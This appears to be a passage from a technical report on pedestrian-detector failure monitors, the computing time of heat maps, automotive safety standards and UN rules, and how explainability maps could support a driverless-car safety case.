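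*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested whether a monitor does better when it can compare several frames. It used a LiDAR detector and counted missed road users, including pedestrians, up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The monitor reduces each feature map to five statistics, such as the mean and maximum, and tracks them over four frames. This raised the AUROC from 0.686 for a single frame to 0.704.

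TRIM's false alarm rates are far too high for a usable warning. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained a miss. The table converts the published rates into approximate numbers of frames.

| Share of misses caught | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 460 | 1,220 | 73% |
| 95% | 870 | 3,870 | 82% |

At the higher setting, a car that braked at every warning would brake in most frames. Yatbaz and colleagues describe TRIM as a lightweight supervisory signal to combine with other evidence, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

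Using the detector's own confidence as the warning did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which raises the top confidence score. On a busy street, the detector can detect a bus with very high confidence and still miss a pedestrian.

Neither LFA nor TRIM identifies which object the detector missed. They may be more useful for choosing which recordings to keep, because a false alarm then takes up only some storage and an engineer's time. The engineer could look for missed pedestrians in the flagged frames, then investigate those misses with heat maps and image edits.

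### Computing time in the car

At ten frames per second, a system has 100 milliseconds to process each camera frame. The published times below come from different hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on a small YOLO detector, Kirchknopf and colleagues | About 500 ms per map |
| ODAM, Zhao and Chan | About 2 ms per map |
| D-RISE with 5,000 masks, Petsiuk and colleagues | About 70,000 ms per map |
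| LFA | Under 1 ms per frame |
| TRIM, final network only | 0.159 ms per frame |

TRIM's figure excludes the time needed to extract and summarise the feature maps. Summarising them took less than a millisecond on a powerful graphics card.

Maps for 20 pedestrians in one frame would take ten seconds at the speed Kirchknopf and colleagues report, but 40 milliseconds at ODAM's speed, so gradient maps are not inherently too slow for a car. Mask-based maps are much further from real time. Florez-Zela used 2,000 masks per map, so each detector run would have to take at most 0.05 milliseconds to finish one map within 100 milliseconds. Florez-Zela recommends D-RISE for offline or periodic audits, and suggests lighter methods or fewer masks for use on board.

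Computing heat maps quickly would not be enough to make them good warnings of missed pedestrians. The car's software would first have to pick a discarded candidate box to explain, and it already has that box's score.

### What standards and rules ask for

A company that wants to put driverless cars on the road usually has to argue that they are safe enough. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL 4600, a standard for products that operate without human supervision, is built around the safety case. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case with explicit claims and provides long lists of prompts for writing it. OECD's catalogue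 entry *ANSI/UL 4600* adds that the standard covers the reliability of machine learning and of sensing the surroundings.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function is not good enough, as when a detector misses pedestrians in fog. According to Stocco and colleagues, it includes failures caused by unfamiliar outside conditions and by weaknesses inside the model. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 21448 is insufficient for highly automated vehicles and that companies need UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as well.

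ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) deals specifically with AI in production vehicles. ISO says it sets out properties that can support a convincing claim that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, but does not detail methods such as deep neural networks. Its headings include root causes, categories of evidence, safety analysis based on test results and safety measures during operation, but none in clauses 1 to 14 mentions heat maps or explainability. *LFA* interprets the specification as calling for run-time monitoring, which a company could provide without heat maps.

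The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulations are based on a safety case and a safety management system. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the other main requirements as virtual, track and road tests, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, calls the rules technology-neutral and performance-based, which suggests that manufacturers can choose their own diagnostic tools.

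The published summaries of ISO 21448, UL 4600 and the UN rules do not mention heat maps. Summaries leave out detail, so a company should check the full clauses before telling an assessor that a standard requires such maps or that they are irrelevant to it.

Explanation may become a larger part of the UN rules. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' (2026) summary of its paper, Japan is concerned that these systems' decisions are hard to inspect and that root causes are hard to find after accidents. The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through a company's processes for data, testing and monitoring, instead of technical tests for each product. A heat map could be one record of an investigation under either approach, but neither summary mentions heat maps.

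### Heat maps in a safety case

The best reason to include heat maps is that a detector can test well while relying on a bad cue. If nearly all pedestrians in the training and test footage are on zebra crossings, a detector that depends on crossings will score well. A map could prompt engineers to test for that dependence before the car drives somewhere with fewer crossings. Borg and colleagues also argue that maps could help outside auditors, including non-experts, understand which parts of an image mattered, and could show whether a model uses the same kind of pixels for different groups of people.

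Heat maps can also mislead non-experts, because an auditor who sees a pedestrian highlighted may assume that the detector is sound. The company also chooses which maps to show. Even if it draws 20 detections at random, and every map is accurate and shows no bad cue, such a cue could still affect up to 14 per cent of detections, at 95 per cent confidence. The sample would also leave out pedestrians the detector missed.

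A safety case can avoid these problems by giving the maps a narrow role.

| Claim | What a heat map contributes | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers looked for misleading cues | A record of what they examined | How they chose the images, and what they did about each suspected cue |
| The detector does not depend on zebra crossings | A reason to test crossings | Detection rates with and without crossings, with control edits |
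| The detector finds enough pedestrians | Nothing | Miss rates on representative footage, broken down by conditions and type of pedestrian |

A Grad-CAM map can support a company's claim that it searched for a particular weakness, but the claim that the detector lacks that weakness has to rest on tests on edited images. For example, if engineers remove the crossing beneath 300 independently chosen pedestrians and the detector still finds all of them, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that removing crossings loses no more than about 1 per cent of such detections.

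The company should accompany any map it submits with enough information for an assessor to repeat and challenge the analysis:

- the detector version, layer, target score and colour scale
- the rule for choosing images, written before anyone saw the maps
- a weight randomisation test on the same detector
- deletion results compared with random maps and filled boxes, on footage from the roads where the car will drive.

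Florez-Zela makes the last of these a condition for using heat maps in debugging, monitoring or a safety case, because in his audit the maps' faithfulness varied with the footage. If the company retrains the detector or expands to another city, it needs to repeat the tests, since the old maps came from a different network or different streets.
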